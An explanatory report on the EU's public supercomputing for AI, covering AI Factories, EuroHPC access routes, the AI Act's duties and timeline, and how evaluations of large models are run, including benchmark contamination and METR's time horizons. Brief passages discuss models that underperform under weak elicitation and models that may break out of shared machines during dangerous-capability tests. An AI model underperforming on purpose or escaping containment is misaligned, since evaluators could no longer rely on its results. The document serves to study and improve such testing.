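# Testing and evaluating large AI models in Europe: the public infrastructure and the EU AI Act

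## What is being supported, and why Europe needs it

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on a vast body of text until the network predicts that text well. Its developers do not program its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell from the parameters what the model can do or where it will fail. People therefore test it by giving it tasks, recording the answers and debating what they show. In the European Union, public money helps researchers and start-ups do this work, mainly by funding supercomputers and the staff who help people use them. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 also requires some developers to share their test results with outsiders.

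### The offer of January 2024

On 24 January 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed setting up "AI Factories" around Europe's public supercomputers. Each would have a one-stop shop where start-ups and researchers would get help with "algorithmic development, testing evaluation and validation of large-scale AI models" (European Commission, *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs*, 2024). The quotation is missing a comma after "testing", since the Commission's fuller *Communication on boosting startups and innovation in trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024), adopted the same day, lists testing, evaluation and validation separately. The Communication assigns the help to service centres attached to the supercomputers.

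The plan built on a smaller step in November 2023, when the Commission and EuroHPC, the EU body that buys and runs public supercomputers, committed to opening the machines to AI start-ups, according to a statement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2023). They also launched a competition in which up to four start-ups would win computing time and share a €1 million prize. The Council added the AI Factories to EuroHPC's legal mandate later in 2024, through Regulation 2024/1732.

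The Commission's argument was mostly about cost. In its Communication, it counted more than 600 European start-ups working on generative AI, a third of them developing models, and noted that renting commercial cloud computers is expensive for a young company. It estimated that a public supercomputer could save each start-up or research group tens of millions of euros and cut the time needed to train a large model from 6–9 months to a few weeks. The Communication includes no calculation for either estimate. A commercial cloud with as many chips would train the model about as fast, so the advantages of a public supercomputer are its price and access to the chips at all.

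Both figures concern training. The Communication offers much less argument for supporting testing and evaluation, apart from a footnote saying that public bodies may also use the supercomputers to test and evaluate generative models. The better reason for public support of evaluation is legal and practical. Many of the models that European hospitals, banks and town halls use come from companies outside Europe, and a European authority that cannot examine them has to rely on the supplier's claims.

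### One model from training run to release

To illustrate each kind of help, suppose a start-up in Riga trains a small language model, with seven billion parameters, to summarise and draft official letters in Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian.

In *algorithmic development*, the team decides how to split text into the word fragments ("tokens") that the model reads, how quickly to adjust the parameters, and how to spread the work over several hundred chips so that few sit idle. Support staff at a supercomputing centre can help a lot, because a program that runs well on eight chips may stall on eight hundred.

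While the model trains, the team keeps back some of the text and checks at intervals how well the model predicts it. The usual measure is the average surprise per token,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If $L$ falls on the training text but rises on the text kept back, the model has begun to memorise, and the team stops or changes its settings. Lawyers call the text kept back "validation data". Article 3 of the AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces with the latest changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings and its learning process.

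*Testing* means running the model on chosen inputs and recording what it does. The Riga team writes 500 questions about real letters, such as what the deadline is or which office must reply, and logs every answer. The model gets 390 right, or 78 per cent.

*Evaluation* means drawing a conclusion from that record. With 500 questions the margin of sampling error is about 3.6 percentage points either way, so a rival model's score of 76 per cent would not show which model is better. The team finds that most of the mistakes are in Estonian, tries a clearer prompt, and sees little improvement. It concludes that the model reads deadlines fairly well in the other two languages and badly in Estonian. Another team could conclude from the same log that the Estonian questions were badly written.

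*Validation*, in its ordinary engineering sense, means showing that a model or system is fit for a stated use. Say that a city's housing office wants summaries of the letters it receives from applicants. The relevant evidence is then how the model copes with the office's own letters, including bad scans and angry ones, and whether clerks notice when a summary is wrong. A model can do well in a general evaluation and still be unfit for the housing office. (The confusion with "validation data" is unavoidable, since the Act uses the word for data that help to tune a model, long before anyone has settled on a use.)

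The start-up then releases the model under its own name and becomes a provider under the Act. Until then, the Act generally did not apply to its work, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Models that developers make and use solely for scientific research stay exempt.

### Two customers for one test

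The housing office has seen none of this. It needs *assurance*, which is evidence that lets someone other than the developer rely on a claim about the model. Regulators and the public are in the same position. The start-up's engineers ran the tests to find out what to fix next, and tests that suit that purpose may be of little use to the office.

Suppose that some of the 500 questions had been on the web and slipped into the training text, so that the model had seen the answers. Write $a$ for the model's real ability and $b$ for the points that the leak adds. An engineer who compares Monday's version of the model with Friday's computes

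$$(a_{\text{Fri}} + b) - (a_{\text{Mon}} + b) = a_{\text{Fri}} - a_{\text{Mon}}.$$

If the leak raises both versions' scores equally, it cancels out in the comparison, and the engineer correctly concludes that Friday's version is better. The housing office has only the single figure $a_{\text{Fri}} + b$, which includes the leak's effect. If the leak adds ten points, the office sees a score of 78 per cent for a model that would score 68 per cent without the leak.

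Repeated use damages a test in a similar way. Suppose the team saves twenty equally good versions of the model. Each would get 78 per cent right in the long run, but they make random errors on different questions. The best of the twenty will score between 81 and 82 per cent on average, by luck alone. The engineers can safely pick that version, but publishing its score as the model's accuracy would mislead readers. This is why the Act distinguishes validation data from "testing data", which Article 3 defines as data used for an independent evaluation to confirm a system's expected performance before release.

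Conversely, an evaluator who keeps the test questions secret and reports only a pass or a fail gives buyers good reason to trust the result but leaves developers with almost no information for improving the model.

How a test was run matters even more when it checks for dangerous abilities. A developer may report that its model failed to write working attack software, but a model can fail because the prompt was weak, a tool was missing or it was allowed too few attempts. Because the result is reassuring, the developer may not want to look further. An outsider therefore needs to know who ran the test, on which version of the model, how hard the testers tried and what the test left out. Engineers working on their own model know most of this without writing it down.

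The Commission aimed the help it offered in January 2024 at developers, and its Communication describes support for start-ups and innovators. A service centre that helps a start-up test its model works for that start-up. Other people are responsible for providing assurance to outsiders under the AI Act.

### Who does what

Six kinds of body recur in this field.

- The **European Commission** proposes EU laws, runs most of the funding programmes and enforces the AI Act's rules for the largest models.
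- The **AI Office** is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models; in law it has no separate existence, since Article 3 equates references to the Office with references to the Commission.
- **EuroHPC**, in full the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, had 33 participating states in early 2024, alongside the Commission and three private associations.
- The **Joint Research Centre (JRC)** is the Commission's in-house science service, whose researchers do technical work for the departments that make policy.
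- **ENISA**, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises EU bodies and Member States on protecting networks, products and services from attack.
- **National authorities** come in two sorts under the Act: notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the organisations that assess products, and market surveillance authorities, which check systems already on sale.

The last group is incomplete. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which the think tank Future of Privacy Forum updated after the summer's changes to the law, reports that Italy and Ireland were among the countries with market surveillance authorities in place, while several others had not yet appointed authorities for certain AI systems.

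A start-up will also come across schemes that have little to do with training a model. Besides the AI Factories, the European Commission's *Support ecosystem for AI innovation in Europe* lists Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which are large sites for trying out nearly finished products, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system under an authority's supervision. The Riga start-up would go to an AI Factory to train its model, and a firm that built the model into a product might use one of these facilities or a sandbox.

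### The AI Act's two sets of duties

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for uses of AI, and both sets can apply to the makers and buyers of a large language model.

One set of rules in the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must document the model and give information to the companies that build on it, whatever those companies use it for. Providers of the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they find.

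The other set concerns high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, and determining eligibility for essential public benefits. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system used as a safety component in a product covered by one of these laws counts as high-risk if that law requires a third-party assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

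A housing office that uses the Riga model to summarise letters is probably outside the high-risk rules. If a software company builds the same model into a system that judges which applicants are eligible for housing support, the company becomes the provider of a system that very likely falls under Annex III. The company is then responsible for the system's accuracy, even though another firm trained its most important part.

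Supervision is divided similarly. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models, AI systems from the same company or group as their underlying model, and AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other systems, so they would oversee the eligibility software.

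Legislators staggered the dates from the start. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of them when it took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Applies from | What applies | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on governance, on the bodies that assess products, and on penalties (except fines for model providers) | Unchanged |
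| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the Commission's power to enforce the model duties and to fine model providers | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems that fall under the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in products that fall under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 |

The two unchanged dates are in Article 113 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* reproduces as amended. The later two are in the Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the product date moving by exactly a year. Older guides that give August 2027 as the end of the roll-out are out of date, though one August 2027 deadline remains, for providers whose general-purpose models were on the market before August 2025.

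As of December 2026, the model duties are in force but the high-risk requirements are not. The AI Office has begun to use its powers. Mondaq reports that it sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and that one group of requests covered safety, security and independent external evaluations.

The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards for high-risk systems, in setting up national authorities and in arrangements for assessing conformity. They judged that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much to be justified. Of the two customers, the delay mainly affects the outsider. A start-up can still test its own model as it likes, but a buyer has to wait longer for an agreed standard and for an official responsible for checking.

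The high-risk rules will not apply to a system whose first unit was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that sells its eligibility software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment, though to public authorities only until that deadline. It would struggle to argue that the design was unchanged if it later replaced the language model inside.

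## Public supercomputers and the help that comes with them

The Riga start-up would take its model to an AI Factory. The Council of the European Union defined this term in *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) as a supercomputer, or part of one, that suits AI, together with a data centre, support services and skilled staff. The regulation took effect on 9 July 2024 and lets EuroHPC buy machines meant mainly for training large general-purpose models, and add AI chips to supercomputers it already has. EuroHPC owns the new machines, and a host, typically a national computing centre, runs them.

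Much of the regulation concerns the support services and data connections around the supercomputer. Each host must open the one-stop shop that the Commission had proposed, and its service centre must help with testing, evaluation and validation, as well as with programming tasks such as running one program on many chips at once. When EuroHPC picks a host, it must judge the support team's experience as well as the site's data connections. The Council did not specify what help with evaluation must include, so a centre could offer anything from a page of instructions to a team of specialists.

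Article 16 of the amended law gives testing, evaluating and validating large general-purpose models and new AI applications the same priority as developing them. It also gives priority to other AI work and science that need a supercomputer. However, the same article restricts access to proposals "for developing" trustworthy and ethical AI in line with EU values. A start-up that tests its own model clearly qualifies, but a university group that tests other people's models without developing any qualifies only if reviewers read "developing" broadly.

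The EU pays up to half of a supercomputer's purchase price and up to half of its operating costs, which include support services and so the salaries of the people who answer users' questions. The host's country, or the group of countries behind the host, covers the rest, sometimes with help from other EuroHPC members. The first calls for AI Factories followed this pattern. They offered €2 billion, half from two EU programmes and half from the participating states, according to Science|Business' *EU launches €2B call for AI factories to support start-ups and researchers* (2024).

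Whoever pays also gets computing time. The EU's share of the time on a machine matches its share of the total cost and cannot exceed 50 per cent; the rest belongs to the countries that paid for it. Start-ups and small companies can use up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share, according to slides from the AI and robotics group ADR Association (2025). At most, then, the EU-wide route for start-ups can take up

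$$0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.15,$$

or 15 per cent of a machine's time. A country can give start-ups more out of its own share.

### Applying for computing time

EuroHPC hands out time in GPU hours. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computing, and one GPU hour is one such chip working for an hour. The Riga team can estimate its needs with a common rule of thumb, that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. For seven billion parameters and a trillion tokens, that gives

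$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times 10^{12} \approx 4.2\times10^{22}$$

operations. A recent AI chip manages perhaps $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, so the run needs about 29,000 GPU hours, or twelve days on a hundred chips. Older chips could take three times as long. Teams also need trial runs, and some runs fail, so a sensible application would ask for about twice the estimate.

| Access mode | Who it is for | Size | Wait | Length |
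|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms and start-ups new to supercomputers | Small | 2 working days | 1–3 months |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups with experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | 4 working days for approval | 1–3 months |
| Large Scale | Firms training or running large models | Over 50,000 GPU hours | 10 working days after one of two monthly cut-off dates | Up to 1 year |
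| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, firms in EU-funded projects | Varies | Up to 1 month after a cut-off date | 6 months |
| Regular Access | Large research projects, not only in AI | Varies by machine | Up to 4 months after a cut-off date | 1 year |

EuroHPC JU sets out the terms for start-ups in *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls*. A start-up could use Playground to check that its code runs, then move to a larger tier. Spread over three months, the Fast Lane ceiling is enough to run only about 23 chips continuously. At its doubled estimate of 58,000 GPU hours, the Riga team would have to apply under Large Scale.

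Supercomputer time is free for start-ups and other small AI companies. Larger firms can pay for what they use, according to the operators of LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Public authorities can apply under the science route, so in principle a town that wants to test an openly available model could ask for time itself. EuroHPC JU accepts applicants from well beyond the EU, including Britain, Türkiye and Tunisia, for machines it acquired before 2020.

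Playground applicants face an eligibility and technical check but no competition. For the larger grants, outside experts score each proposal. Chris Stylianou of EuroCC Cyprus, a national support centre for supercomputing, has described the scoring in the 2024 AI call. Two experts scored each proposal out of five on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the plan. Proposals needed at least three points on each criterion and ten in total, and those that passed received computing time in the order they arrived. EuroHPC JU still uses these criteria for AI science projects. They suit teams with new models, but a team that wants to repeat somebody else's test carefully, which is often what a buyer needs, will find it harder to score well on innovation.

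The official waiting times also depend on a machine having room. The grants website Granted AI has an undated copy of the Large Scale call with a notice that MareNostrum in Barcelona and the AI section of LUMI were closed to new allocations because of exceptionally high demand.

The Czech centre IT4Innovations lists a "Benchmark Access" mode among EuroHPC's routes for 2026. The name can mislead people who want to test models, because a benchmark here measures how fast a program runs on a given machine, not how well a language model answers questions.

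### What the support staff do

The work usually begins with *porting*, or making a program run on a machine it was not written for. LUMI uses AMD chips while several other EuroHPC machines use Nvidia's, and the lowest layers of AI software differ between the two. A team that has only rented Nvidia chips from a cloud company can lose weeks to porting.

The next job is to split the model. Training needs memory for each parameter, the next correction to it, and a running record of past corrections, which together commonly take 16 bytes per parameter. The Riga model would need 112 gigabytes, more than a typical chip in these machines can hold. Staff can divide the arithmetic of each layer among several chips, or place different layers on different chips. They can then run many copies of the split model side by side, each reading different text. All these methods make the chips wait for messages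 from one another.

These waits matter more as the machine grows. If a fraction $s$ of the work cannot be shared out, $n$ chips speed up the program by a factor of

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

With $s$ at one per cent, eight chips make the program about 7.5 times faster, but 800 chips make it only 89 times faster, wasting nearly nine-tenths of the allocation. Staff therefore run a *profiler*, a tool that records what each chip is doing from moment to moment. It often reveals an ordinary problem, such as chips waiting for a slow disk.

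After the main training run, staff may help with *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the team wants, in this case good summaries of official letters. They may also install an evaluation harness, the software that feeds questions to a model and scores the answers, and set it to run on each saved version. Staff with the right background can also warn the team that its questions are too easy or have leaked into the training text. Higher access modes come with more help. Newcomers in Playground get an introduction to the machine, and Fast Lane users get expert support.

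The website of OpenEuroLLM, a project building open language models for European languages, has a rare account of daily work on these machines. Thomas van Osch of SURF, the Dutch organisation for research computing, leads the project's work on supercomputers and also calls himself a "model babysitter". He describes seventeen steps, from preparing the data and testing how well the program spreads across chips to models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, with stops in Amsterdam, Kajaani, Barcelona, Bologna and Jülich. He also covers monitoring the run and what happens when the loss, the average surprise per token, starts to rise. None of the steps is named for testing the finished model, but the account is mainly about training, so this proves little about how the project evaluates its models. The account does fit the general pattern, in which keeping a long run going takes up much of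 the experts' time.

### What users owe in return

According to EuroHPC JU, users of AI Factories generally commit to acknowledging the machine in their publications, taking part in events that publicise the work, and filing a report when their allocation ends. Individual calls can add conditions. The general commitments do not require a start-up to publish its model, test questions or scores, so free computing time alone gives outsiders no evidence about a model's quality.

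The start-up Radium used Leonardo, the EuroHPC machine in Bologna, to build general models that could help radiologists find disease, according to EuroHPC JU's *Big data, bigger compute, smarter radiology*. A hospital considering a product based on these models will want to know how often they miss a tumour, which a record of computing time on Leonardo doesn't show. OpenEuroLLM, by contrast, promises to release its data, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics, which would let other people rerun its tests.

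### Nineteen factories and up to seven gigafactories

By February 2026 EuroHPC had bought 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI Factories, with 13 smaller "antennas" to extend the service (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The largest AI Factory has up to 25,000 advanced processors, which the Council considers enough to develop "mainly middle-range AI models" (*Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, 2026, which became Regulation 2026/150).

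This law extended EuroHPC's mandate to *AI gigafactories*, sites with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. An earlier version of the *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) put the cost of each site at €3–5 billion. Because of that cost, the EU gave up its usual half-and-half funding arrangement. Private consortia will build and own the gigafactories, and public bodies will commit in advance to buying computing time. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the call limits the EU's purchases to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. The EU has committed €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which legislators have yet to adopt.

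EuroHPC opened the call for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The first deadline, 12 November, was moved to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension, to 30 December 2026, for the second lot, apparently the one for large sites. The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027. EuroHPC wants sites running within 18 months of selection, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), so they may not be ready for teams that need computing time before the second half of 2028.

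Some prospective bidders doubt the business case. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays interviews by another outlet, Reporter, says that few companies want to rent computers to train their own models. It also reports complaints that capacity must be split equally between training models and using them, when demand is closer to 30 per cent training and 70 per cent use. These remarks are anonymous and second-hand, and come from people who would benefit from better terms. The point about demand still matters for evaluation, because testing a finished model means running it, which counts as use. The Council defined a gigafactory as a site for a model's whole life, including large-scale use, whereas the AI-optimised machines of 2024 are meant mainly for training.

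### The grand challenges

Ordinary access modes spread computing time thinly, but EuroHPC and the Commission have also run two competitions that concentrate it on a few winners. The first, the *Large AI Grand Challenge* of November 2023, was open only to small companies. Each winner would get €250,000 and two million GPU hours on LUMI or Leonardo, according to *Large AI Grand Challenge* by AI-BOOST, the EU-funded project that ran the competition.

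On 13 February 2026 the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition with one winner. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) sets the award at up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year. On the largest AI Factory alone, 2.5 per cent would be 625 chips running all year, or about 5.5 million GPU hours, more than a hundred times the Fast Lane limit. Because the percentage applies to all of EuroHPC's machines, the grant could be considerably larger.

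Applicants to the Frontier AI Grand Challenge had to be companies under EU control, though universities could join them, and they needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all the EU's official languages. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026), from Cineca, the Italian centre that hosts Leonardo, also lists the requirements for the model: at least 400 billion parameters, a modular design, full alignment with the AI Act, and open publication of its parameters and architecture. On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model covering all 24 official languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

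The terms of both competitions are vague about evaluation. The organisers asked for a model that outperforms state-of-the-art systems on "relevant tasks", but their announcements do not name the tasks, the rival systems or anyone who will check the result. Cineca lists what it calls technical benchmarks for the frontier model, but these cover its size, design and legal compliance, and none is a score. The detailed terms are in a separate Guide for Applicants. Training EUROPA's model may also take enough computation for the AI Act to presume systemic risk, in which case the law would require an evaluation whatever the competition's terms.

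The openness condition probably helps outside testers more than any benchmark the organisers could have named. Once EUROPA publishes the parameters, anyone with enough chips can test the model without Domyn's permission.

### How well the machines suit evaluation

Simple tests need little computing power. Scoring the Riga model on its 500 questions would take one chip a few minutes, well within what Playground offers. A model of EUROPA's size needs more. At two bytes per parameter, 400 billion parameters fill 800 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes about ten chips, which a start-up or a university could still get.

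Tests of *agents*, models that work through long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, are harder to run on supercomputers. Supercomputers mostly run jobs in batches, where a user requests a number of chips for a number of hours and the job starts when they become free. This suits training, which keeps the chips busy and can save its progress and rejoin the queue if it runs out of time. An agent spends much of its time waiting for tools to respond, which leaves the chips that hold the model idle.

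Suppose that an evaluator has 200 tasks of two hours each and a model that occupies ten chips. Running the tasks one after another takes

$$200 \times 2 \times 10 = 4{,}000$$

If the evaluator runs fifty tasks at a time, and the model keeps up, the full set takes eight hours and uses only 80 GPU hours. The poor fit between these tests and supercomputers is therefore partly an engineering problem, and even running the tasks one at a time, which uses more GPU hours, stays far below the Fast Lane limit. It is harder to give each of the fifty agents a separate computer that the evaluator can wipe afterwards. Common tools for this need administrator rights, which shared supercomputers do not usually give visitors, and many centres restrict internet access from the machines that do the computing.

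Closed models are a more basic obstacle. Their makers keep the parameters private and charge customers to send questions over the internet, so a researcher can't load such a model onto Leonardo, even with a large grant of computing time. The researcher can send the questions from a laptop and use the supercomputer to grade the answers with an open model, but EuroHPC grants GPU hours, so the researcher must find money for the fees elsewhere. Many of the models that European hospitals and banks buy are closed, so the public machines are least useful for testing the products that buyers know least about.

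Testing a model for dangerous abilities can put other users of a shared computer at risk. An evaluator who wants to check whether a model can break into other computers, for example, should not do so on a machine that holds other people's research. The Council's definition of a gigafactory includes secure access for users, which mainly keeps intruders out. Preventing a model from getting out requires further precautions, and a shared computing centre has little reason to take them for occasional evaluations.

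EuroHPC's calls set their limits in GPU hours and let users divide the time between training and testing, so the size of an allocation doesn't show how much evaluation takes place. Users already file a report when their allocation ends. EuroHPC could use that report to ask how they split the time, and then publish the totals.

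## How an evaluation of a large model is run

Running a model on a set of questions is the easy part of an evaluation. Evaluators must first decide what claim they are testing and which tasks are relevant to it. After running the model, they must score the answers, calculate the margin of error and describe their work in enough detail for others to check it.

Official guidance on running evaluations is recent. NIST, the US standards institute, opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, followed in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Both deal with tests that a computer can score, and the Network's guide is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing tests. For agents, METR, an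 American non-profit that tests the most capable models, gives a detailed public account of daily practice.

### Stating the claim

The Riga team can't test the claim that its model is good at official letters, because no result would clearly contradict it. The team could instead test whether the model names the right deadline and the right office at least 85 per cent of the time when given a letter of up to two pages from a public body in one of the three countries. This test leaves out long letters, poor scans and the tone of the summary. The International Network advises evaluators to write down such exclusions and to measure each skill separately. A model may give the wrong deadline because it misread the Estonian or because it miscounted thirty days, and a single total score doesn't show which.

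How to run the test also depends on its purpose. A housing office wants to know how the model usually performs with the settings its clerks will use. An official worried about cyberattacks wants to know the most the model can do for a skilled user, which requires a different procedure even if the tasks are the same.

A shared facility could, at little cost, provide a colleague with no stake in the result to read the claim and file a dated copy before work starts, a practice researchers call preregistration. In the Network's version, evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model.

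Without such a record, a badly framed claim tends to show up only in the conclusions, when a result about one kind of task becomes a statement about general ability. METR, for example, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

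### Choosing the tasks

Most evaluators start from public benchmarks, and the common harnesses include many of them. The Network recommends reading some of the items and finding out how the benchmark's makers score them. Evaluators should also check that the benchmark isn't *saturated*, meaning that the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them.

The history of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability, shows how much a careful check can miss. The test consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. The model sees a bug report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if hidden test programs accept it. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

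In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the hidden tests required details, such as a function name, that the bug report did not mention, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

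The auditors had picked problems that a strong model found hard, so the rate does not apply to the other 362. Still, 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

Some models had seen parts of the benchmark in their training text, a fault known as *contamination*. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a feature from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. A buyer can't tell from these results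 how many points each model gained from contamination.

Evaluators can look for contamination by testing the model on newly written questions. If the Riga model got 78 per cent on its 500 old questions and 66 per cent on 100 new ones of the same difficulty, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten points, so the twelve-point gap would be just large enough to suggest a leak. A leak that raised the score by five points would probably go unnoticed.

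A shared facility could help most by keeping a bank of unpublished questions, so that many evaluations share the cost of writing them. NIST has started such a programme in the United States. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Europe would need question banks in its own languages, which the next section covers. The bank also needs protection from model suppliers, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can keep the questions sent to it. When METR tests open models through a hosting company, it requires one that retains no data.

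Even good benchmarks soon stop being useful. After the audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. When it later audited that benchmark, it reported that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A facility would have to budget for new tasks every year or so.

### Measurement ceilings

A test can also run out of hard tasks. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which one can write as

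$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $P$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. Locating $h$ reliably takes tasks on both sides of it, and the supply of very long ones is small.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which gave tighter estimates for the strongest models. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

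The human times are uncertain too. METR usually takes the average time of the people who finished a task, and uses expert estimates where it has no reliable times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the error margins around the horizons by 14 per cent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. The analysis is a pseudonymous forum post and AI wrote nearly all its code, but the code is public.

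Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for them. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Policymakers who treat every tenfold increase as the same amount of progress will sometimes be badly wrong.

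METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful.

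The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks have a deeper fault. Evaluators prefer tasks with a clear right answer because a computer can score them, so benchmarks leave out the messier parts of real work. He argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter time horizons than the benchmarks suggest. The company data are also biased, because staff choose which jobs to give a model. METR agrees with part of the criticism, since its own studies found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. The remedy for buyers is to test models on their own work, which no general facility can do alone.

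### Setting up the harness

Evaluators rarely write their own harness, the software that runs the test. The four tools described here are free. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, handles both simple questions and agents. The research group EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which suits question-and-answer benchmarks on open models because it can read the probability that the model gives each possible answer. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Moonshot. For very large jobs, METR (2026) has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations in the cloud, and reports that at least one government unit uses it.

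A free tool can still measure the wrong thing. Open models need markers that show where a user's message begins and ends, and a harness that omits them can make a good model score poorly without producing an error message. A test of a hosted model may measure an altered version, because hosting companies sometimes store parameters with fewer digits to save memory or reduce how much text the model can read at once. A scoring rule that accepts only "14 March" will mark "14.03." as wrong.

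These faults are hard to see in an average score. The Network therefore advises evaluators to start with a few items, read the complete output, and compare the score with published figures. If the Riga model gets 90 per cent in Latvian and exactly zero in Estonian, the evaluator should suspect a fault in the harness before concluding that the model can't handle Estonian.

An AI Factory could save each team this work by keeping tested copies of one or two harnesses and unaltered copies of the main open models on its machine. The harnesses have to work on the centre's own chips. Tests of dangerous abilities also need containment, which a later section describes.

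### Eliciting what the model can do

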